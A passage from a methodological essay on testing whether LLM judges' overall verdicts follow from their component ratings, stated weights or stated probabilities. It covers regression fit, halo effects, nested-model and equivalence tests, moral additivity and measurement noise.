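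Such decisions can change a result several times over. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), 30 of 210 replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't yield a full set of verdicts. Leaving out those replies gave an error rate of 4.72% per verdict, and counting all the missing verdicts as errors gave 18.3%.

Noise also lowers the fit. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reran GPT-4.1 as judge on the same 500 questions and responses from a later version of Arena-Hard. At temperature zero, the result (win, tie or loss) changed between identical runs on 21.2% of the questions. Feuer and colleagues' figures don't separate this variation from a consistent departure from the rubric. But their ratings and verdict came from the same reply, so noise is a weaker explanation than it would be with separate sessions.

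A judge may also base its overall score partly on something outside the rubric, or ignore the rubric altogether. Both would be failures here, since the prompt limited judges to the five criteria. A low R² doesn't show which one occurred, and they need different fixes. If the judge is using another criterion, adding it to the regression should improve the fit. If the judge is ignoring the rubric, rewording the rubric should make little difference to its verdicts.

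Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, treat all the unexplained variance in overall scores as bias in the judge. They use R² to measure how far the scores might be off, and they compress the scores and add random noise so that small differences no longer look meaningful. This cautious approach penalises a judge for unreadable replies and for adapting its weights to the question as much as for real incoherence. The paper uses the same four judges, so it doesn't show whether newer ones do better.

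### Averages over many judgments

Arena-Hard Auto ranks models from individual verdicts using a method related to Elo ratings. It converts each verdict into wins and losses, counting a strong preference three times as heavily as a slight one, and estimates the model strengths that best fit them. When Feuer and colleagues ran their regression on the converted scores, R² was 0.998 for the linear fit and 1.000 for the quadratic fit. They argue that the conversion hides how inconsistent the underlying judgments are.

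Averaging alone could produce most of this fit. Suppose differences between the models that wrote the responses account for 10% of the variance in both the verdicts and one criterion's ratings, and the rest is unrelated noise. For single judgments, the R² between verdicts and ratings is 0.01. Averaging both over 500 questions reduces the noise enough to raise the R² between the models' averages to 0.96. A judge could therefore look almost perfectly coherent even if its verdicts on individual questions had almost nothing to do with its ratings.

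The quadratic figure is even less informative. Each set of models in the study has at most 12 members, so if the regression used one row per model, a quadratic with 21 parameters could fit any scores exactly.

Yorke's repeated runs show the same cancellation in practice. Between two identical runs, 105 questions changed result, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, so the overall score moved by only about one point out of 100. Even a shift that small can change the ranking when models are close. In three identical runs, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28. A judge that is noisy on single questions can still be good enough for ranking models, but not for acting on a single verdict, and an R² between averages doesn't measure how reliable single verdicts are.

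### Newer judges

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to an up-to-date measurement in *JudgeProfile*. They gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of responses and asked which response was better overall. They also asked which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, humour or factual accuracy, with a separate call for each attribute and each order of the two responses. For 19 of the judges, they report how often a logistic regression on a judge's attribute ratings predicted that judge's overall choice in five-fold cross-validation.

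On average, the regression predicted 82% of choices correctly, ranging from 72% for a small DeepSeek-R1 model to 87% for Gemma 4 31B. Guessing would get about half right. If both choices are equally common and the regression errs equally often in each direction, 82% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.64 between predicted and actual choices, or an R² of about 0.41. On the same assumptions, R² ranges from about 0.19 to 0.55 across the models.

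Cao and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-32B, the judge with the worst fit in Feuer and colleagues' study. The regression predicted 82.4% of its choices, which is about average and better than the 79.6% for the much newer DeepSeek V4-Flash. This makes it unlikely that DeepSeek-R1-32B's overall judgments have no consistent relation to its judgments of the parts. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because Cao and colleagues used 87 attributes instead of five and left out ties and unreadable verdicts. These differences could plausibly explain the gap between the results, since the regression included more of what influenced the judge's choices and unreadable verdicts couldn't be miscounted as ties.

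### High fits in summaries, dialogues and essays

In *What makes the whole?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Bhat and Varma found much higher values. They tested four models with three prompts on four datasets of summaries, dialogues and essays, asking for an overall quality score and scores for separate traits. The trait scores explained between 75.5% and 93.4% of the variance in the overall scores.

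Bhat and Varma nevertheless doubt that the models built their overall scores from the trait scores. They ranked the traits by their influence on the overall score, for models and for people, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. τ was between −0.07 and 0.20. With five traits, a τ of 0.20 would mean that models and people agreed on the more influential trait in six of the ten possible pairs, compared with five expected by chance.

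Bhat and Varma also damaged one trait of a text at a time and checked how the scores responded. Suppose the regression gives coherence a weight of 0.5, and someone shuffles the sentences of a summary so that its coherence score falls by two points. If the overall score is based on the trait scores, it should fall by about one point, plus any effect from changes in the other traits. They found that models whose overall scores were highly predictable from their trait scores did not reliably respond this way. This test gives better evidence than the regression because it changes one trait instead of relying on whatever mixture of traits the texts happened to have. It works only if the damage is large enough to notice and leaves the other traits mostly unchanged.

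One possible reason these fits are so much higher than those on Arena-Hard Auto is that the cases may vary more. Suppose a judge follows the same rule on two sets of texts, with an unexplained variance of 0.25 on both. If the components contribute a variance of 1 on one set, R² is 0.80. If the texts in the other set are more alike and the components contribute only 0.25, R² is 0.50. A set of essays that runs from very bad to very good therefore gives a better fit than a set of close comparisons, even if the judge is no more coherent.

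Bhat and Varma attribute the differences they found to the rubric. The way the prompt structured the evaluation accounted for 38.4% of the variance in their measures of how models combine trait scores, and the choice of model for only 2.2%. Well over half of the variance came from neither. They tested only four models, so the 2.2% may also mean that those four were alike. In Feuer and colleagues' study, all the judges used one rubric, and R² still ranged from about 0.10 to 0.74. If the choice of model usually matters as little as Bhat and Varma found, much of that range probably came from something other than how the judges combined criteria, such as their ability to follow the output format.

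### Why a high R² is weak evidence

Halo alone can produce a high R². Imagine that a judge reports its general impression of a text as its overall score. Then it scores five traits, each time reporting the same impression plus some random variation. The trait scores had no part in the verdict, but they predict it well, because averaging five noisy copies of the impression removes most of the noise. If every pair of traits has the same correlation r, the regression has an R² of

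R² = 5r ÷ (1 + 4r)

Correlations of only 0.38 to 0.74 are enough to produce the whole range of R² that Bhat and Varma found.

Even where the traits do influence the verdict, high correlations between them make their weights hard to estimate. Suppose a model gives almost every essay the same score for argument as for style. For those essays, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 predict the same overall grade as weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The predictions differ only for the remaining essays. An essay with 8 for argument and 6 for style would get 7.6 with the first weights and 6.4 with the second, so if there is only one such essay, a chance difference of a point in its grade could reverse the conclusion about which trait has more weight.

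The next table shows the same problem with less extreme correlations. The judge's true rule is 0.8 × argument + 0.2 × style, with no noise, and both scores have the same variance. Each row gives the R² between the judge's verdicts and the predictions of a wrong rule, after adjusting for scale.

| Rule used for prediction | Argument and style unrelated | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
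| Equal weights | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Weights reversed (0.2 and 0.8) | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Style alone | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.87 |

When the component scores have a correlation of 0.9, a rule that ignores the judge's main criterion still explains 87% of the variance in the overall scores. A researcher who saw only that figure might well conclude that the judge graded on style.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed problems such as predicting students' grades and distinguishing psychiatric diagnoses. He found that improper linear models, which are weighted sums whose weights nobody has optimised, often predicted better than expert judges did. The weights can all be equal, or even random as long as each has the right sign. This is useful for prediction, because the exact weights hardly matter, but it makes it harder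 to find out how a judge reached its verdicts. If almost any weights with the right signs predict the verdicts well, good predictions are little evidence that the judge used a particular set.

Language models' judgments behave similarly. Cao and colleagues replaced each judge's fitted weights with those of another judge, Qwen3.5-27B, but kept the judge's own attribute ratings. The share of choices predicted correctly fell only from 82.2% to 79.9%, although the weights of different judges had an average correlation of 0.61. The original weights also had an advantage because they were tested on the same cases used to fit them.

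More data can make the weights more precise, but when five components all correlate at 0.93, a regression needs about 11 times as many cases to estimate each weight as precisely as it would with unrelated components. When Cao and colleagues split all their data in half and fitted each judge's weights on each half, the two sets of weights agreed closely, with a reliability of at least 0.91 for every judge. Within single datasets of roughly 600 to 4,500 pairs, a similar check gave average correlations of only 0.19 to 0.78. Those regressions estimated 87 weights, so a study with five components would need fewer cases. Still, imprecise weights could partly explain why Bhat and Varma found low agreement between models' and people's rankings of traits. A comparison like theirs is most informative when each ranking also holds on a new set of texts.

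Even a reproducible weight can be misleading. If the model scores one component less reliably than another, the regression will usually give the less reliable component too little weight and attribute some of its effect to the more reliable one. Collecting more cases doesn't correct this, but averaging repeated ratings of each component helps. Scoring the components in separate calls also helps, since it reduced halo effects in most of the models Sunkavalli tested.

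A language model may not score an aspect of a text well even when asked about it separately. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) compared language models' scores for second-language learners' writing with human scores for particular aspects of it. In some cases, a model's overall score agreed with the human scores for an aspect better than the model's own score for that aspect did. Strong agreement with human scores for each aspect is therefore not enough to show that the model can tell the aspects apart.

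### The human baseline

People's overall ratings don't follow neatly from component scores either. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers rate 900 texts, most of them written by language models, from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A separate group marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, repeating itself or stating something false. The researchers then regressed the overall ratings on the errors using the lasso, which gives zero weight to error types that don't help predict the rating.

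Six of the ten error types had some weight. Refusals lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it much less. The four types with no weight, which included harmful content, each appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts. That was too few to measure their effect, so the zeros are not evidence of indifference to harm. A test of a language model likewise can't measure the weight of a component that hardly varies across its cases.

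The low weight for factual errors may also be partly due to unreliable measurement. Annotators agreed much less about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect) than about refusals (0.94), and unreliable components tend to get low weights. Crowdworkers also missed many factual errors that the researchers found through careful checks, especially in texts with an assertive tone. They couldn't take into account errors they didn't notice, however much they cared about accuracy.

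The halo effect influenced human annotators too. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed them some responses that a model had written for a different request. These should have scored badly for relevance but no worse for factual accuracy, because the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The annotators still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. In a further experiment, the researchers deliberately made texts more or less assertive, and a third group's ratings of assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. Assertiveness wasn't on the list of errors, but it could "explain" 46% of the variance in quality by itself.

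Hosking and colleagues had separate groups rate the parts and the whole, so the overall raters can't have based their verdicts on the component ratings, and whatever fit remains must come from the texts. Cao and colleagues made a similar comparison for language models by replacing each judge's attribute ratings with the majority rating of all 19 judges and refitting the weights. The regression then predicted 82.0% of a judge's choices, against 82.2% with the judge's own ratings. For DeepSeek V4-Flash, the majority's ratings predicted its choices better than its own did, at 82.3% against 79.6%. The judges' overall choices follow qualities that other judges also recognise, but most of the fit would remain even if no judge had consulted its own ratings.

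## Comparing constrained and free models

An R² measures only how well one rule fits. Comparing two regressions on the same verdicts can also show whether a stricter rule would fit as well, or what a looser one would pick up. The *constrained model* fixes some of the weights, or the form of the equation, in advance, based on a hypothesis about how the judge reaches its verdicts. The *free model* estimates them from the verdicts. The test is how much worse the constrained model predicts the verdicts. If the hypothesis is true, it should do almost as well as the free model.

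Three hypotheses matter most for coherence:

| Hypothesis | Constrained model | Free model |
|---|---|---|
| The judge uses the weights it states | Weights in the stated proportions | Any weights |
| Effects add up | A weighted sum of the components | The sum plus squares and products |
| Nothing outside the components matters | Components only | Components plus other features of the case |

In each row, the constrained model is a special case of the free one, so it can't fit better on the cases used for fitting. The comparison tests whether the free model improves the fit by more than chance would.

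### A worked example

Suppose a language model gives each of 200 essays an overall grade and separately scores each one for argument, evidence and style. It also states that argument counts for 50% of the grade, evidence for 30% and style for 20%. The squared distances of the grades from their average add up to 1,000, which is called the total sum of squares.

The first regression tests the stated weights:

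overall = a + b × (0.5 × argument + 0.3 × evidence + 0.2 × style)

This regression estimates only a and b from the data. They let the judge grade more harshly than its component scores suggest, or use a wider range of grades, without counting either as a departure from the stated weights. The regression leaves 500 of the 1,000 unexplained. Estimating all three weights freely leaves 400, and adding essay length leaves 360.

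The F statistic compares each improvement with what useless parameters would achieve by chance:

F = (fall in the unexplained sum ÷ parameters added) ÷ (sum still unexplained ÷ (cases − parameters in the free model))

The stated-weights model has two parameters and the free-weights model has four, so F = (100 ÷ 2) ÷ (400 ÷ 196) ≈ 24.5. For length, F = 40 ÷ (360 ÷ 195) ≈ 21.7. If a constraint were true, F would usually be near 1. It would have a 5% chance of exceeding about 3.0 in the first comparison and a 5% chance of exceeding about 3.9 in the second.

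The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead charges a fixed price for each parameter:

BIC = n × ln(unexplained sum ÷ n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of cases and k is the number of parameters. A lower score is better. With 200 cases, each parameter adds a penalty of 5.3 points, so including it lowers the score only if the better fit takes off more than that.

| Regression | Parameters | Unexplained | R² | F | BIC | R² ÷ noise ceiling |
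|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated weights | 2 | 500 | 0.50 | | 193.9 | 71% |
| Free weights | 4 | 400 | 0.60 | 24.5 | 159.8 | 86% |
| Free weights and length | 5 | 360 | 0.64 | 21.7 | 144.0 | 91% |

Both measures reject the stated weights and favour including length, but neither shows how much these departures matter. The last column, which assumes a noise ceiling of 0.70, helps show this. At that ceiling, 300 of the 1,000 is variation between repeats that no rule could explain. The stated weights leave 500 unexplained, so only 200 of that is a failure of the rule. Free weights recover 100 of the 200, and length recovers another 40. The remaining 60 must come from something else, such as interactions between components or another unlisted feature.

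How much of the improvement is attributed to the weights and how much to length depends on which is added first. Longer essays may also have better arguments, so if length had been added first, some of the improvement now attributed to the weights might have been attributed to length. The comparison is worth running in both orders.

The formulas also assume that each row is a separate case. If the model graded each of 200 essays three times, treating the 600 grades as separate cases would inflate F. The simplest fix is to average each essay's grades first.

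### Held-out comparison and equivalence testing

With enough data, an F-test will reject almost any constraint, because hardly any rule is exactly true. Suppose adding length had reduced the unexplained sum only from 400 to 398. With 200 essays, F would be about 1. With 20,000 essays and the same proportional reduction, F would be about 100, although length would matter just as little.

Comparing predictions on held-out cases emphasizes how much the two models differ in prediction error. The researcher takes the difference between the two regressions' squared errors on each held-out case, then resamples the cases to get an interval for the average difference. The constrained model can predict better even if its constraint is slightly wrong, because the free model has more weights to estimate, and errors in those estimates add to its prediction error.

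If the component scores are highly correlated, even badly wrong weights can predict the overall judgment well. In that case, the stated weights get only weak support from a constrained model that predicts slightly worse than the free model.

Failing to reject a constraint doesn't show that it holds either. With very few essays, almost any constraint would survive. To show agreement, a researcher needs an *equivalence test*, which starts by fixing the largest departure that would be too small to matter. The constraint passes if the data rule out anything larger. The usual version runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which amounts to checking that the whole 90% interval lies within the margin. Suppose the margin for length is 0.2 grade points per standard deviation:

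| Study | Effect of length (90% interval) | Differs from zero? | Equivalent to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 essays | 0.05 (−0.25 to 0.35) | No | No |
| 3,600 essays | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.12) | Yes | Yes |

The large study found a negligible effect of length. The small study found no effect, but it couldn't have ruled out a large one.

### Additivity in moral judgments

*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models add up a person's good and bad acts. Its benchmark, Moral Composition Arena, has 229 descriptions of people who did one thing, such as giving a homeless person a spare sandwich or drinking with a colleague during work hours. It also has 160 profiles of people who did two.

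The profiles use 20 of the acts, one for each combination of five moral areas (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and four levels (extreme virtue, minor virtue, minor wrong and extreme wrong). Each profile pairs two acts from different areas.

Ten models from nine companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, saw two people at a time and chose the morally better one. Each model made about 1,700 choices between single acts and 1,200 between profiles, for 29,134 choices in total. Zhang and colleagues converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each person starts at 1,000, the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, and a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning.

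The constrained model predicts a profile's rating from the sum of its two act ratings. It explained 73% of the variance on average, ranging from 56% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 80% for Qwen3.5-Flash.

The more telling test compares profiles with nearly the same sum. Profiles with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong had an average sum of 2,119.0, and profiles with two minor virtues had 2,120.1. An additive judge should rate the two groups about equally. The models rated the first group 35.0 points higher (95% interval 24.5 to 43.0), and the difference was in the same direction for all ten. Zhang and colleagues call this an extremity premium. The effect is modest, since a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons.

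The premium persisted in several checks. It was 35.4 points when the relation between the sum and the profile's rating could be curved, and 40.1 points when only profiles whose sums differed by at most 20 points were compared. The rating of an act that wins every comparison may understate how good the model judges it to be, which would make an additive judge seem to favour extreme acts. Dropping profiles with acts that had won or lost every comparison raised the premium to 42.6 points.

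The ten models provide less independent evidence than their number might suggest, because they all judged the same profiles in the same pairs and the same order, and the profiles contained only five different extreme virtues. The intervals reflect noise in the models' choices but not the selection of acts, so another set of acts could give a noticeably different premium.

People may not share this premium. In a comparison of selected profiles by 25 participants, an average of 91% agreed with the models when one person's acts had a much higher total. Agreement was 62% on the contrasts that tested the premium, and the interval included 50%.

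### Calibrating with a synthetic judge

Zhang and colleagues also found that profile ratings were compressed. When the sum of the act ratings rose by 100 points, the profile's rating rose by only 86. The models' judgments might actually be compressed, or the effect might come from estimating two sets of ratings from limited comparisons.

To measure how much of the compression came from the rating procedure itself, they simulated a perfectly additive judge. It took each model's act ratings as the true values of the acts, valued each profile at the sum of its acts, and always chose the profile with the higher value. They ran its choices through the same two-stage rating procedure ten times per model, with new schedules. The true slope was 1 and the procedure recovered 0.973 on average, so the procedure accounts for only a little of the compression. The corrected slope for the real models was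 0.889.

This is a good way to check any complicated test of coherence, but Zhang and colleagues report the synthetic judge's slope without its R² or premium. The R² would show how much of the missing 27% is noise from rating each profile on 15 comparisons. The premium would show whether the rating procedure favours extreme acts.

### Why a good fit doesn't identify the rule

Zhang and colleagues relied on matched profiles because any rule in which every act counts will produce verdicts that a sum predicts well. They credit this point to the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, who studied human moral judgments in 1972.

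A sum can fit a judge's verdicts well even if the judge ignores one of the two acts. For example, a judge might consider only the worse of a person's two acts. If the four levels have the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, the sum explains 72% of the variance in this judge's verdicts across all 16 combinations, almost exactly what Zhang and colleagues found for the real models. In the matched contrast, however, this judge would prefer the person with two minor virtues to the person with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong, while the ten models preferred the opposite.

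However, the benchmark can't distinguish adding from averaging. Every profile has two acts, so the average is always half the sum and predicts equally well. Distinguishing them requires varying the number of acts. Suppose a judge knows that someone has done one very good thing, rated 8, and then learns of a second good thing, rated 2. The verdict rises to 10 if the judge adds the ratings but falls to 5 if it averages them. The psychologist Norman Anderson was studying this question in human impressions by 1965.

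The same ambiguity affects rubrics. If every essay has scores for the same three components, adding and averaging are indistinguishable. They can be told apart when a component doesn't apply, such as evidence in a poem. An adding judge gives no points for it, while an averaging judge leaves it out and gives the other components more weight.

### Testing whether a stated probability is complete

We can test the hypothesis that only the components affect the verdict by adding other features, such as essay length, to the regression, but nobody can list every feature. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids this problem when the component is a probability and the verdict is a decision.

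Suppose a doctor gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease but treats only some of them. If the 30% reflects everything the doctor knows about each patient's risk, the choice of whom to treat may be arbitrary, but it can't be related to who is ill. If the treated patients turn out to be ill more often than the untreated ones, the doctor must have acted on something the 30% left out. In general, once the stated probability is known, the action should not help predict the outcome.

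Yamin and colleagues tested this by comparing two nested predictors of whether each patient had the condition. One used only the language model's stated probability, and the other also used the model's action. Both were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They measured how much adding the action reduced the mean squared error on patients not used for fitting.

They used four medical tasks: heart disease and diabetes, with data from real patients, and fever and infant colic, with cases from networks of probabilities that an expert in children's medicine had built. Four language models judged 200 patients per task, five times each. In one session the model gave the probability of the condition. In another it either diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred. The percentage reductions in error were:

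| | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 | 15.2 |

The 95% interval was entirely above zero for all four models on heart disease, but for only four of the other twelve combinations of model and task. Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated probabilities leave out some of what the models act on, but not much for the strongest models.

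The lack of a clear gain doesn't always rule one out. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the interval on fever ran from −0.24% to 0.14%, which excludes any meaningful gain. On colic it ran from −0.4% to 11.4%, so the action might add nothing or a lot. The same model's zero on diabetes may be uninformative, because an action that hardly varies can't predict anything. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, a follow-up with the same models and tasks, that some models almost always deferred in some settings.

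A second test, of the statistical dependence between action and outcome, found a violation in all 16 combinations. I'm wary of this result because several of the predictive gains are practically zero. One possible explanation for the mismatch is that the five repeats for a patient share an outcome and often an action, which can look like dependence. Yamin and colleagues kept all of a patient's repeats on the same side of each split in the random forest comparison, but they don't describe a similar precaution for the dependence test.

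The approach also assumes that the harm from an action depends only on whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model underestimates the risk for older patients but also diagnoses them at a lower probability of illness, because it gives more weight to missed illness at that age. Its diagnoses would then help predict who is ill even after accounting for its stated probabilities, although those probabilities were its actual estimates.

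### The monotonicity test

A model that states random probabilities and acts at random would pass the test above, because its actions would be unrelated to anything. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require the model to move towards actions that are better if the patient is ill as its stated probability of illness rises.

With only two actions, this means diagnoses should become more common as the probability rises. Deferral adds a third action whose rank is unknown. Yamin and colleagues sorted the stated probabilities into five groups and calculated how often the model took each action in each group. They then looked for a way to assign each action a value between 0 and 1 so that the average value would rise from every group to the next. Their statistic is the smallest of these rises under the best set of values, so a negative number means no set of values works.

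The statistic was clearly positive in nine of the 16 combinations and compatible with zero in six. Only Llama on fever violated the condition, and only slightly, at −0.011.

Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions together are all that such data can test. If a model satisfies both, its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a roughly rational agent that really holds the stated probabilities. This doesn't prove that the model holds them, because a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its estimates and still pass. Passing is also little evidence that the probabilities are consistent with each other. When they checked the same models against the law of total probability, those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well there.

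A related result seems more favourable to the models. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models overestimated their chances, but their decisions to accept or decline roughly maximised expected utility given those estimates. However, Barkan and colleagues estimated a separate utility function for each model, which could hide a mismatch between its estimates and its decisions. After some failures, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far fewer jobs while its stated chance of success fell only a little. They attribute this to risk aversion, but it could also mean that the stated chance no longer reflected everything behind the decision.

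### One estimate behind sixteen answers

In September 2026, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* applied a broader constraint, that a single number underlies many different answers about the same case. Nine models each judged 500 cases in three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment had the higher average result. For each case, a model gave a probability, two likelihood ratings and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

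The constrained model gives each case one underlying estimate. Each decision depends on it through a simple equation with its own a and b:

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of the underlying estimate

The weight b must be positive, so a higher estimate always makes "yes" more likely. The researchers then inferred the estimate from the probability and ratings and used it to predict the decisions, and did the same in reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, and R² was between 0.6 and 0.9. Weaker models were much less predictable.

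They also fitted two freer models, one that gave each case two underlying numbers instead of one, and another that replaced the straight-line relation with a flexible increasing curve. Neither predicted noticeably better than the constrained model. This is what we would expect if the constraint is true, though they didn't set a threshold for how small a difference would count as equivalent.

A model with one underlying estimate can still make inconsistent decisions. Twelve of the 13 decisions were four decisions, each framed in three ways. One framing was an instruction to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another stated that missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. The third offered a bet that gained four points if the patient was ill and lost one otherwise. All three imply the same 20% threshold. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were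 close to the instructed ones in every framing. Weaker models applied different thresholds to equivalent problems, and often required a higher probability before accepting a bet. Two of their answers may therefore contradict each other because the models turn an estimate into a decision inconsistently, rather than because they have two estimates.

The researchers also repeated the test of whether a decision predicts the outcome, this time holding the inferred estimate constant instead of a single stated probability. For highly capable models, the remaining relation between decision and outcome averaged less than 5% of its scale. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier, less favorable ones because the measure is different. The inferred estimate also draws on all 16 answers, including the decision under test, which can hide part of what the decision adds. Leaving that decision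 out of the estimate would give a cleaner test.

### How noise in the components misleads

If the component scores are noisy or rounded, other features will seem to influence the verdict even if the judge is perfectly consistent. This is the main pitfall in testing whether anything besides the component scores affects the verdict.

Suppose a language model bases its overall grade entirely on its view of an essay's argument. When it reports a score for argument, it reports that view plus some random variation, so that 80% of the variance in the scores is real. Essay length has a correlation of 0.6 with the model's view but no effect of its own on the grade. A regression should give argument a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0, with everything measured in standard deviations. With 200 essays and a total sum of squares of 1,000, typical results are:

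| | Argument scored once | Average of five scores |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on argument | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Weight on length | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Unexplained without length | 200.0 | 47.6 |
| Unexplained with length | 179.8 | 46.4 |
| F for length | 22 | 5 |

With single scores, the F statistic for length is about 22, as large as in the worked example, where length seemed to be a real influence. Length improves the fit because a single score is a noisy measure of the model's judgment of the argument, and length is also correlated with that judgment. The apparent effect of length in the worked example could be entirely due to the same noise.

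Rounding does the same to probabilities. Suppose a model accurately estimates the probability of illness as 0.46 for one group of patients and 0.54 for another, but reports 0.5 for both. If it diagnoses only the second group, its diagnoses predict illness better than its stated probability does, even though it based them only on its own unrounded estimates.

This matters for the medical results, where the stated probabilities had a standard deviation of about 0.10 between repeats. The size of the effect depends on how widely the probabilities are spread. If a model's estimates are accurate and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it diagnoses everyone above one half, noise of this size makes the action reduce the error by about 1%. If the model squeezes the same estimates into the range from 0.3 to 0.7 when it reports them, the reduction is about 9%. Noise in the actions would lower both figures.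 So noise could account for much of the average gain of 5% or 6% in the stronger models, though it seems less likely to explain Llama's 30% on diabetes.

Yamin and colleagues checked whether poor calibration was to blame. They adjusted the stated probabilities with isotonic regression, which replaces them with the non-decreasing sequence of values that best fits the outcomes, and found that the dependence between action and outcome remained. In most combinations it grew, and for GPT-5 with high reasoning on heart disease it rose from 0.08 to 0.33 on their measure. They interpret this as a deeper mismatch between stated probabilities and decisions. But isotonic regression usually merges many probabilities into a few steps, which is a form of rounding, so some increase should be expected even from a consistent model.

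Part of the noise comes from the model's reasoning. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* had two models write several separate chains of reasoning about the same case and give several probabilities after each chain. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the chains. A probability and a decision from separate sessions may therefore rest on different reasoning, in which case the decision adds information, as a second opinion would.

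### Remedies

Averaging repeated component scores is the easiest remedy. Yamin and colleagues already had five probabilities for each patient, and averaging them would have cut the noise from about 0.10 to about 0.045. But averaging may not be enough to fix a significance test. In the essay example, it cuts the weight on length to a quarter of its size, but F is still about 5 because the regression also becomes more precise. The size of the weight is therefore a better guide than its significance.

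An *errors-in-variables* regression can also use the variation between repeats to correct for noise directly. It subtracts the noise variance from the variance of the component before estimating the weights. In the essay example, this gives the correct weights of 1 and 0, even with single scores. The method assumes that the noise in the components is unrelated to the noise in the verdict, which is another reason to collect component scores and verdicts in separate sessions. It doesn't correct for rounding, because a model that always rounds to the same number will look noiseless. Using finer scales and combining several differently worded questions both help with rounding.

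A researcher concerned about differences in reasoning can have the model reason about the case once, then ask for the component and the verdict in two separate continuations of that reasoning. Neither answer can then influence the other, but both start from the same reasoning.

Noise in the stated probabilities can undermine a conclusion about other influences without undermining one about weights. In their follow-up, Yamin and colleagues estimated the ratios at which the models traded off missed illnesses against false alarms. Averaging five stated probabilities changed these ratios by less than 2%, and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 changed them by at most about 2.5%. These small changes suggest that the ratios are robust, although the added noise was only half as large as the noise already present. They didn't use averaged probabilities to repeat the test of whether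 actions predict outcomes, which is more vulnerable to noise.

The most general remedy is to simulate a consistent judge, as Zhang and colleagues did for additivity. The researcher treats the averaged component scores as the judge's real views, computes verdicts from them with the constrained rule, and adds noise to both to match the variation across repeated judgments. Running the full analysis on many of these datasets shows what results to expect from a judge with no other influences. If the F statistic for essay length is 22 with the real judge and usually about 20 with the simulated ones, there is no reason to think that length affects the grade.

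## Comparing the weights a model states with the weights it uses

Fixing a model's stated weights in a regression tests all of them together. Comparing each stated weight with the one recovered from the model's judgments also shows which components the model overstates or leaves out. But this comparison is fair only if both weights measure the same thing, and they often don't.

### Asking for weights

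The psychologist Paul Hoffman proposed in 1960 that judges divide 100 points among the components, and researchers still use this method widely. It forces a trade-off, since more points for argument leave fewer for style, but judges can't use it to show that a component counts against a case. They can do that with a signed scale from −100 to +100, on which someone looking for a flat might give rent −100 and natural light +40. With ratio weights, the judge gives the least important component 10 points and says how many times more important each of the others is. With a ranking, the judge gives only the order of importance.

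How people are asked for their weights seems to matter little. In 1975 Cook and Stewart compared seven methods on two kinds of application, one with three components and one with seven, and the number of components made much more difference than the method. With three components, the stated weights explained 72% to 76% of the variance in people's judgments, depending on the method, and regression weights explained 79% to 83%. With seven components, the stated weights explained 49% to 58% and regression weights explained 67% to 76%.

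### Putting both on the same scale

A weight's effect on the overall score depends on how much its component can vary. Suppose a model grades essays by the rule 0.5 × argument + 0.5 × style. In one class, the argument scores range from 2 to 10 and the style scores only from 6 to 8.

| | Argument | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Weight per point | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Range of scores | 8 | 2 |
| Effect of the whole range on the grade | 4 | 1 |
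| Effect as points out of 100 | 80 | 20 |

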